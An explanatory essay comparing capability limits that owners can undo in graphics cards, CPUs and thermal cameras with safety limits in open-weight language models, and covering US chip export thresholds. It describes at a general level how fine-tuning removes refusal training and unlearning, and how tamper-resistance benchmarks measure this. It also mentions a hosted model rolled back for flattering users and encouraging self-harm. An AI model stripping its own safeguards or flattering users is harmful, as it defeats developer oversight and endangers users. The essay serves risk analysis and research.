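# Capability limits that buyers can undo, in chips and in released model weights

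## What does it mean for a buyer to undo a capability limit?

Hardware makers sometimes sell a product that does less than its parts allow, and AI developers similarly publish models trained to withhold certain abilities. In both cases, the buyer has the whole product, including the limit, and can try to remove that limit.

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games, with software that detected when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by around half. In its announcement, Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021), Nvidia said it did this so that the cards would go to gamers.

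In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. It had trained them to refuse certain requests, such as those for illicit advice. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

### What the buyer holds

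A maker can limit a graphics card in its silicon, its firmware or its driver. The silicon is the physical circuitry, fixed at the factory. Firmware is software stored on the card that controls how the hardware runs, such as its voltage and clock speed. The driver is a program on the owner's computer that passes work from the operating system to the card. Nvidia put the mining limit in the driver that the RTX 3060 needs on Windows or Linux, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate halved in launch driver*.

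An owner can replace a driver by installing another file, but changing the silicon takes physical work on the chip. A maker can therefore strengthen a limit by tying these layers together. When a journalist doubted that a driver alone could hold back miners, Bryan Del Rizzo, a public-relations director at Nvidia, replied that a "secure handshake" between driver, silicon and firmware protected the limiter (TweakTown, *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*).

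A language model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces, and a fairly short program that runs them. To train the model, a computer feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over an enormous body of text. The model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gibibytes, which fits on a single large graphics chip. OpenAI says the training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 240 years on one of them, and anyone can download the result for free.

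Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. Developers use it to shape how a model responds, including when it refuses, and owners use the same procedure to adapt a model to their own work. Both uses change the same numbers, the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and rewrite all of them, so no part of the model is fixed the way a chip's silicon is.

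### Declined, suppressed or absent

How an owner can undo a limit depends on how much of the restricted ability the product still has. In the simplest case, the product has the full ability but restricts its use. The RTX 3060 could mine at full speed, but its driver slowed the card when it detected mining, while games still ran at full speed. Refusal training similarly teaches a model to turn down certain requests without removing what the model knows about them.

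A maker can also suppress an ability, so that the product performs badly at something it could otherwise do, regardless of who uses it or why. Nvidia's CMP cards, which the company sold alongside the RTX 3060 only for mining, are an imperfect example. They had a lower peak voltage and clock frequency, but Wuebbling said the lower settings improved power efficiency and that the cards did not meet the specifications of a gaming card, so it is unclear how much speed an owner could have gained by raising them.

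For models, the leading candidate is unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction when it reads hazardous material, and keeps the model close to its original state on harmless material. The paper describes the outcome as removal, but unlearning may turn out to be suppression, because a model that still holds a fact but can't produce it will fail the same exam as a model that has lost it.

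Finally, the ability may be absent. The CMP cards had no display outputs, so no setting could make them produce a picture. The equivalent for a model is data filtering, in which the developer leaves material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI also did this with gpt-oss, screening the training text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But the ability is absent only to the extent that the filtering works, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites a test that found it ineffective for gpt-oss. One model can thus have several limits at once, and knowing what the developer did to it is not enough to tell which kind of limit an owner will encounter.

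The data, computing power, time and skill needed to restore a capability depend on how it was limited. If the model refuses to use its knowledge, the owner only has to change its behaviour, since the knowledge is already in the weights. If the knowledge is suppressed, it may take some work to draw out, but the owner doesn't have to start from nothing. If the knowledge is missing, the owner has to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model, which takes suitable data and perhaps the expertise to recognise it.

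Software cannot supply a connector or circuit that a chip lacks, but a model's owner can add missing knowledge by changing the weights. Li and colleagues concede that users may put hazardous material back into a filtered model by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make this laborious. On that view, an owner can undo every kind of limit in released weights, and the kinds differ only in how much work that takes.

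### Owning the weights and renting access

Experiments on these limits usually assume that the owner has full access. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an adversary with unrestricted use of the weights but a bounded amount of computing, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once. They justify the bound by noting that someone prepared to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards instead.

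The argument is sound within its limits, but it leaves a wide range of effort unaddressed. One percent of the gpt-oss-120b training run would be 21,000 chip-hours, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning use far less than that. A safeguard that survives the smaller effort has not been tested against an owner willing to make the larger one.

None of this applies to a hosted model, where the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send and receive text. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but only through a service the provider runs. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute lists what a host can do: monitor use, run classifiers that flag suspicious text, ban users, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and withdraw the model. Releasing the weights ends these options permanently,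 because copies can run on private machines that nobody monitors.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

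A developer of open weights can still take down the download page, which slows the spread, and can ship a content filter alongside the model. But as AISI points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the filter is a separate program, and the owner of a copy can choose not to run it. The developer therefore has to rely on limits built into the weights. The permanence of a release worries AISI, but it is also part of what users value, because they can keep their data to themselves and build on a model that no provider can alter or retire.

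A chip maker is somewhere between the two positions because it cannot recall a card but keeps issuing drivers. In March 2021, one of Nvidia's own developer drivers accidentally removed the mining limit. A later driver restored it, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Such an update reaches only the owners who install it.

### How experimenters tell that a limit has gone

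To check whether a graphics card's limit has been undone, one can simply run the slowed task and time it. The RTX 3060 managed about 40 to 45 million hashes (the trial calculations of mining) per second without the limiter and 20 to 25 million with it, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. Nobody can responsibly test a model's weapons knowledge that way, so researchers measure it indirectly before and after someone modifies the model.

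One of these is compliance with harmful requests, which experimenters measure by giving the model a fixed list of such requests and counting how often it complies. Tamirisa and colleagues use a list from HarmBench, a public test collection, and define safety as the share of attempts that fail to draw out a harmful answer. StrongREJECT is a finer-grained measure that scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure of harmfulness, partly because its automatic grader agrees well with human judges. In the paper's experiments, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated with increases on three other safety tests, at between 0.54 and 0.71, so the tests measure related but not identical things. All of them mainly measure whether the model will comply,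 and a convincing answer can still be wrong.

Researchers test models for dangerous knowledge with a proxy test, a harmless test whose score stands in for a dangerous ability. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions; an earlier version had 4,157. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous facts instead of the facts themselves, on the theory that a model that lacks the surrounding expert knowledge will lack the hazardous knowledge too.

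Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 percent. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A score that climbs back after fine-tuning therefore shows that relevant knowledge has returned, but not that the model could guide anyone through building a weapon.

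The remaining measurement is general ability, and the standard test for it has been MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing again earns 25 percent. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9 percent, and the paper estimated expert performance at about 90 percent. By August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 90 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Scores this high make MMLU a poor way to rank strong models, but it can still show whether a modification has damaged one.

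Careless fine-tuning can wreck a model. The wrecked model may agree to every request yet be useless, and a test that measures only compliance could still count its limit as undone. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies more with unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. In their main comparison, a modified model may lose at most 10 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, so a model that started at 60 would have to score at least 54. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for wider damage. When scores on it fell by 10 percent or more, scores on each of four other tests, covering instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding, fell by at least as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

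The requirement matters less for proxy tests, since a model that has lost its wits will not get hard virology questions right.

Developers of safeguards have to pass the same check. Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. They note that a developer could meet this definition by overwriting the weights with random noise. An owner on a limited budget could recover neither dangerous nor useful abilities from such a model, so their evaluations report general ability as well as safety.

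How much loss to allow is a matter of judgement. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that preserving general ability may not be necessary for every successful attack, and treat the rule mainly as a guard against mistaking a high harmfulness score for a real risk. An owner who wants one dangerous skill might accept losing a fifth of the model's performance on history and law, but under the 10 percent rule that attack would count as a failure.

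## How are chips deliberately limited, and which limits have buyers undone?

Chip makers limit performance to sell one design at several prices, to reserve a product for certain customers or, with the chips Nvidia makes for China, to comply with export law. They can set the limit in the design, at the factory, in the firmware, in the driver or only in the terms of sale. The later a limit comes in that list, the less an owner has to change to undo it and the more easily other owners can copy the method.

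### Where the limit sits

The firmest way to limit a chip is to leave a circuit out of its design. Intel's 12th-generation Core processors, code-named Alder Lake and launched in November 2021, combine fast "P-cores" with smaller "E-cores". *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* (Cutress and Frumusanu, 2021) explains that only the P-cores have the circuitry for AVX-512, a set of instructions that process 512 bits of data at once (sixteen 32-bit numbers, for example). An owner who wanted AVX-512 on an E-core would need a different chip, and having one made would not add the circuitry to anyone else's. The omission mostly makes E-cores slower, since they can still do the same arithmetic in smaller batches.

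A manufacturer can also permanently disable part of a chip by burning through fuses, microscopic links that no software can restore. Manufacturers do this to sell one design as several products, partly because many chips come off the line with a faulty section that has to stay off anyway. To undo this limit, an owner would have to alter the circuitry inside each chip, and would gain nothing if the disabled section was faulty.

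Firmware is easier for owners to access. If a device runs any firmware its owner installs, one person's altered version can work on every unit of that model. Makers guard against this with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Many personal computers have Secure Boot, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as checking the firmware's signature before the machine starts. To get past such a check, an owner needs either a flaw in it or more permissive firmware that the maker has signed.

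If one person writes a replacement driver, everyone with the same card can use it, unless the card checks driver signatures. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Nvidia blocked direct data exchange between its RTX 4090 gaming cards only in the driver, and that in 2024 a startup published a driver that allowed it.

Finally, a maker can leave the product unrestricted and forbid a use in the contract. Any owner can then break the ban without modifying the product, and risks only a legal dispute.

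Digital licences are stricter, because the chip itself checks them before it turns a feature on. Under Intel On Demand, Intel sold server processors with certain features locked and charged extra to activate them. An owner who didn't want to pay would have had to forge a licence or defeat the check, which is much the same problem as getting past signed firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand as a precedent for proposed licences on AI chips.

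The scheme didn't last, reportedly for commercial reasons. Intel archived the scheme's public software project in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* suggests that it probably ended because customers disliked paying to unlock hardware they already owned.

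### Nvidia's mining limiter

Ethereum used to pay people whose computers did the trial calculations that confirmed its transactions, and graphics cards did these calculations well. An RTX 3060 running at full speed could earn around $5 a day in profit in March 2021, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). If the limit halved profit along with speed, removing it was worth about $2.50 a day per card, or $2,500 a day to a miner with a thousand cards.

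Mining was also easy to recognise. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* that it is quite unlike a game, because it consists almost entirely of reading memory at random locations and is limited by memory speed. In Smith's testing, the limiter had not slowed any other kind of work on the RTX 3060, so Nvidia could target miners with little effect on gamers.

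The "secure handshake" that Nvidia said would prevent removal of the limiter relied on signature checks on both the driver and the card's firmware. Within weeks of the launch, gaming and cryptocurrency sites reported that Chinese miners had beaten it, under headlines such as *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. The Block disputed this in *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter*. None of the Chinese miners and mining pool operators its reporters asked had seen a real method of getting the card above 40 million hashes per second.

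Nvidia then undid the limit itself in March 2021, when it sent developers and members of Microsoft's Windows preview programme a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. The signature checks didn't block the driver because Nvidia had signed it.

Nvidia couldn't recall the driver either. It had no expiry date, and copies were soon available on numerous other sites, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the full limiter, so this release gave miners their first version to fall back on, and they could keep it permanently.

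The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked. Tom's Guide doubted that the mistake would make much difference to gamers, since the card had sold out instantly on launch day with the limiter intact (*Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 mining limiter has an embarrassingly easy workaround*).

A corrected driver could not solve the problem because miners could keep using the faulty one. In mid-May 2021 Nvidia began shipping RTX 3060 cards with revised firmware that blocked drivers below a minimum version. It put the same limiter into newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, under the label "Lite Hash Rate". Cards already sold stayed as they were. Nvidia never put a limiter in the top model, the RTX 3090, because it was less popular with miners, who needed too long to earn back its $1,500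 price.

Miners got around the revised limiter in stages. Software first brought the cards back to about 70 percent of full speed, and some miners used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. In March 2022, custom-built cards that avoided the limiter by using a mobile processor appeared on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility*. The hacking group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its terms, but apparently never published one.

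In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, released a program that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. ForkLog reports that an RTX 3080 Ti went from 80 million hashes per second to nearly 117 million. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080* puts the starting speed at 85 to 88 million. The full limit halved a card's speed, which would be about 58 million here, so miners had already undone part of the limit before either starting speed was measured.

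The program did not work at first on two newer models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash soon got them to about 90 percent of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

By then mining had become less profitable, and on September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a way of confirming transactions that needs no mining. About a month later Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer tested the driver on an RTX 3080 Ti with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. The card's speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second, but mining was still nowhere near profitable.

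Miners eventually undid the limiter, but the revised version worked at least partly for most of the time it was needed. It kept at least part of its effect for about a year, and miners then had full speed for only about four months before Ethereum mining rewards ended.

It is harder to tell whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. NVIDIA reported in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* (February 2022) that nearly all its desktop gaming cards of that generation now shipped with the limiter, and that it had limited knowledge of how much mining affected demand. Smith noted that gamers were not the only ones who might benefit, because cards that miners never bought could not flood the second-hand market when the boom ended, as miners' cards had in 2018.

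### A hidden processor unit and a cheap thermal camera

Owners could undo Intel's first limit on the AVX-512 units in its Alder Lake chips, but apparently not a later one. Before the chips went on sale, Intel told reviewers that it would fuse the units off in the P-cores too. A program using AVX-512 could crash on an E-core, and an operating system cannot reliably tell in advance which core a program will run on.

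Cutress and Frumusanu checked anyway and found that an ASUS motherboard let users enable AVX-512 if they disabled the E-cores. The AVX-512 units worked and supported essentially all the AVX-512 features Intel planned for its next server processors. Intel had only hidden the setting in the firmware it supplies to motherboard makers, and several of them had found it.

Nearly every motherboard maker soon offered AVX-512, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Reportedly Kills AVX-512 on Alder Lake CPUs*. Buyers needed no special skill because the board makers had done the work. Intel did not support the feature and warned that it could cause errors, although it performed very well in some programs, including one that runs PlayStation 3 games on a PC.

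Intel first responded with a firmware update that disabled AVX-512, but owners who kept their old firmware were unaffected. In March, TechPowerUp (2022) published a statement from Intel that it would fuse the units off in future chips, along with reports that some batches already lacked the feature. Intel's support page *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?* confirms that certain early desktop chips left the factory without the fuses blown. PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good* treats the matter as settled, with good reason, because a motherboard's firmware can't switch the unit back on once the fuse has blown.

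Firmware also limits some products outside computing. FLIR's E series of handheld thermal cameras, which show heat as an image, ranged from the E4 to the E8. The E4 had an infrared resolution of 80 by 60 pixels and the E8 had 320 by 240, according to Vision Systems Design's *FLIR Systems releases seven new E series thermal imaging cameras*. The E8 recorded 16 times as many pixels and cost about $6,000, compared with $1,000 for the E4.

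In November 2013, the hardware hobbyist website Hackaday reported that a hobbyist had raised the resolution of FLIR's E4 thermal camera to match the E8's by changing the E4's firmware (Hackaday, 2013). New firmware cannot add detectors to a sensor, so the cheaper E4 must already have contained the higher-resolution sensor. Hackaday called the modification "amazingly simple", and other E4 owners could repeat it. One of the site's readers argued that if FLIR didn't limit its cheaper models, every model would cost $6,000.

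### Why some limits lasted

In each of these cases where owners regained an ability, the product still contained the working circuit, and software controlled whether it ran. Better software protection delayed them. A simple change removed FLIR's limit, while the revised mining limiter, which used signatures and required a minimum driver version, was completely defeated only after about a year. AVX-512 stayed off once Intel had disabled the circuit itself.

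Signatures stop outsiders from writing a more permissive file, but the maker can still release one by accident, since it usually has such files for its own testing. Nvidia did so less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale.

The makers mostly applied their fixes to new units. Nvidia put its revised firmware into newly made cards, and Intel blew the fuses in later chips, but units already sold kept their weaker limits.

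How easily others can copy a bypass matters as much as how hard the first one was. Restoring an ability can take the first person a lot of time, skill and equipment, and everyone after that almost none. NiceHash worked out a bypass once, and then any owner of a supported card could install it. The custom-built cards on Goofish also escaped the limiter, but someone had to build each of them. A software limit therefore has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share a bypass. The same is true of limits on a language model, because anyone who removes them by retraining can publish the new weights as a file.

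How hard people tried to undo a limit depended on how much money they stood to gain. Miners could earn more from every card on every day it ran, and NiceHash's whole business was mining. An E4 owner stood to gain a camera worth $5,000 more. Nvidia evidently also considered miners' financial incentives when it chose not to limit the RTX 3090, since the card's price already put many of them off.

These cases are a poor guide to how often limits fail, because broken limits make news and working ones rarely do. The think tank CNAS (2024) lists some restrictions that are in daily use and attract little attention: iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS slightly overstates the iPhone's protection in writing that its mechanism ensures unauthorised applications are blocked, since hobbyists have broken it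 many times, but most iPhone owners have never tried to get round it.

Reports that a limit has failed can also be wrong. Some supposed unlocks for Nvidia's limiter were malware. Headlines in March 2021 suggested that miners had already cracked the RTX 3060, more than a year before NiceHash released its full bypass.

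## How does export law decide the most a chip can do?

The United States requires a licence to send its most powerful AI chips to China, so its officials have to define how powerful a chip is. This is harder when the maker has slowed a chip to sell it there, because the rules then have to specify whether to count the speed it runs at now or the speed it could reach.

### The October 2022 test

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China and said it would refuse most of them by default. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two thresholds.

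The rule set two thresholds. One was for interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory. The other threshold was 4,800 for computing speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

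Both speeds matter for training a large model because the work is spread over many chips that keep exchanging partial results. A fast chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. Multiplying operations per second by their bit length makes speeds for different kinds of arithmetic comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. In the rule's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both come to 4,800.

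The rule measured computing speed at its theoretical maximum, with every processing element running at once. For both speeds, it used the highest figure the maker claims in a manual or brochure. It excluded figures for "sparse" data, which are often twice as high because they assume the chip can skip multiplications by zero. The theoretical maximum overstates the speed a buyer will get, because no real program keeps every element busy. Its advantage is that a limiter that slows particular programs, like the RTX 3060's, would not have lowered it.

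The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, exceeded both thresholds. According to Nvidia's published specifications, it has 432 units for multiplying matrices, each of which performs 256 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick. Each step counts as two operations, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion ticks per second, so the chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992. The chip also has 12 high-speed links of 50 gigabytes per second each, or 600 in total, plus 64 over its ordinary connection to the rest of the server.

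The A800, which Nvidia introduced for China in late 2022, has the same computing speed and therefore the same score of 4,992. It has eight links instead of twelve, which brings its total to 464 gigabytes per second, including the server connection. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so the A800 needed no licence.

The A100 exceeded the computing threshold by only 4 percent, so Nvidia could have complied by slightly reducing its computing speed instead of cutting the links. For its successor, the H100, which scores 15,832, Nvidia would have had to reduce the speed by about 70 percent. Nvidia again cut the links, and the version for China, the H800, has 400 gigabytes per second of high-speed links, compared with 900 on the H100.

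### Settings that someone could change back

If Nvidia had instead shipped ordinary A100s with a driver that held the links to 400 gigabytes per second, each chip would have met the limit when sold, but another driver could have restored the links to 600. The chip would therefore have been "programmable to have" the higher rate and would have needed a licence. A chip limited by firmware would have needed one too, since owners of other products have undone limits of that kind.

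The wording doesn't specify who must be able to do the programming. On a plain reading, a link would also count if only Nvidia could speed it up, using firmware that only Nvidia can sign. That is sensible, since Nvidia once released an unrestricted driver for the RTX 3060 by mistake. A link the maker has physically disconnected would not count, because no program can reconnect it.

Nvidia evidently had this wording in mind. When Reuters reported on the A800 in November 2022, the company said the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", but it did not explain what would stop someone from programming it to do so.

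The phrase may have been written for field-programmable logic devices, which the rule also covers, rather than for slowed-down chips. Customers configure the circuits of these devices after purchase. One commenter told the government that such a chip has no inherent ability to communicate or calculate. Its transfer rate depends on how someone programs it, so a rule limited to the rate a chip "has" would have missed it. But the wording isn't limited to these devices, and it applies equally to an A100 slowed by a reversible setting.

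It applied only to link speed. For computing speed, the rule relied on the theoretical maximum and the maker's claims, which leaves some room for argument about parts that are switched off. The full A100 design has 128 processor blocks, and Nvidia enables 108 of them in the product it sells. The usual score of 4,992 counts only the enabled blocks, and counting all 128 would raise it to about 5,900. Leaving out the disabled blocks is reasonable if they are permanently off, but less so if software could turn them on.

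### Why the bandwidth test went

The test lasted a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had learned that some chips the rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. The A800 and H800 fit that description, since they had all of the original chips' computing speed for AI work. The new thresholds drop link speed, along with the words "programmable to have". In one reply in the rule's preamble, the agency says it was retaining the transfer-rate parameter, but the revised thresholds contain no such figure.

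Two measures replaced it. One, total processing performance (TPP), is the old computing score with a tighter definition. Companies had complained that "operation" had no consistent meaning in the industry, and the agency agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. TPP is still based on a chip's theoretical peak. It counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations and multiplies the total by the bit length. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links were.

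The second measure, performance density, is meant to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by buying more, smaller chips. It is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with advanced transistors. An A100 measures 826 square millimetres and has a density of about 6.0. If a maker cut the design into thirds, each piece would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density. The rule would still cover each piece, because it covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Quarters would fall below the TPP threshold, at 1,248 each, but a buyer would need four of them, and connections between them, to match one A100.

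A lower tier covers chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China after notifying the government and waiting 25 days for objections. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, so whether some chips are exempt depends partly on how the maker advertises them.

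The A800 and H800 were far over the new limits. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but the government told Nvidia within a week that the licence requirement for its fastest data-centre chips applied immediately. That ended the sales, though chips already in China stayed in use.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just under the new thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. The H20 is one of the largest chips Nvidia could make, but it has 15 percent of an H100's computing speed.

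| Chip | TPP | High-speed links (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence needed under 2022 thresholds | Licence needed under 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Because the test no longer included link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice what the H800 had. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. Both help with running a finished model for customers, since producing text one fragment at a time often depends more on how quickly a chip reads the weights from memory than on how quickly it multiplies. The 2023 rule had concentrated on training, and the H20 was much better at running finished models than its TPP suggests.

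In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government agreed to allow sales that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but by then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

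### Training on H800s

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the best-documented case of a buyer using chips with the slower links. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, describes training a model with 671 billion weights on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had been forced to stop selling H800s to China more than a year earlier. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and trial runs.

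The model's design made communication between chips a serious problem. Each layer contains many sub-networks called experts, and each fragment of text goes to only a few of them. This saves computation, but the experts sit on different chips, so data has to move between them. DeepSeek reported that without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that chips could exchange one batch of data while computing on another. They also limited each fragment of data to at most four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip (15 percent) to manage the traffic, though an H100 would also have needed some for this. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a follow-up paper from 2025, adds that the company avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips during training because the H800's links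 made it inefficient.

As far as these accounts show, the links on DeepSeek's chips never ran faster than Nvidia had intended. The company still trained a leading model by reducing the link speed its training needed.

The limit's effect on DeepSeek is harder to measure because nobody trained the same model on H100s for comparison. Some of the engineering also dealt with a bottleneck that the export rule had not created. The H800's reduced links connect chips inside one server. Between servers, DeepSeek used standard network connections of 50 gigabytes per second per chip, which were also common in H100 systems. Sending each fragment to only a few servers mainly reduced the load on those connections. From the numbers, I think DeepSeek lost some speed and had to do a good deal of skilled work because of the slower links, which is a much smaller penalty than one might expect from bandwidth cuts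 of one-third and one-half.

Most of the skilled work also had to be done only once. In February 2025 DeepSeek published its communication software, so other owners of H800s could build on it.

### The rules in 2026

Under later rules, a designer can no longer simply assert that its chip is below the threshold. According to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), factories and packaging companies exporting certain advanced chips have had to presume since January 2025 that the chips belong in the most restricted class, unless they can show otherwise by one of several approved routes.

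In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a licence and have to meet a list of conditions.

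The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the first limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000. The limits appear to have been set to fit chips that already existed.

The conditions also make it a poor strategy to design a chip only for China, like the A800 or H20. A product qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The total computing performance exported to China in that product may be at most half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its export limit would be zero.

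Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips and confirm that their TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale. This is much better than relying on the manufacturer's published specifications, but the rule does not require the laboratory to try to raise the chips' specifications, as an owner might. That omission would matter a great deal for a chip that complied only because of its settings, though it hardly matters for an H200 sold at full speed.

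Few chips have been exported to China under the new policy. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's own restrictions required buyers to keep most of their US-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite US approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

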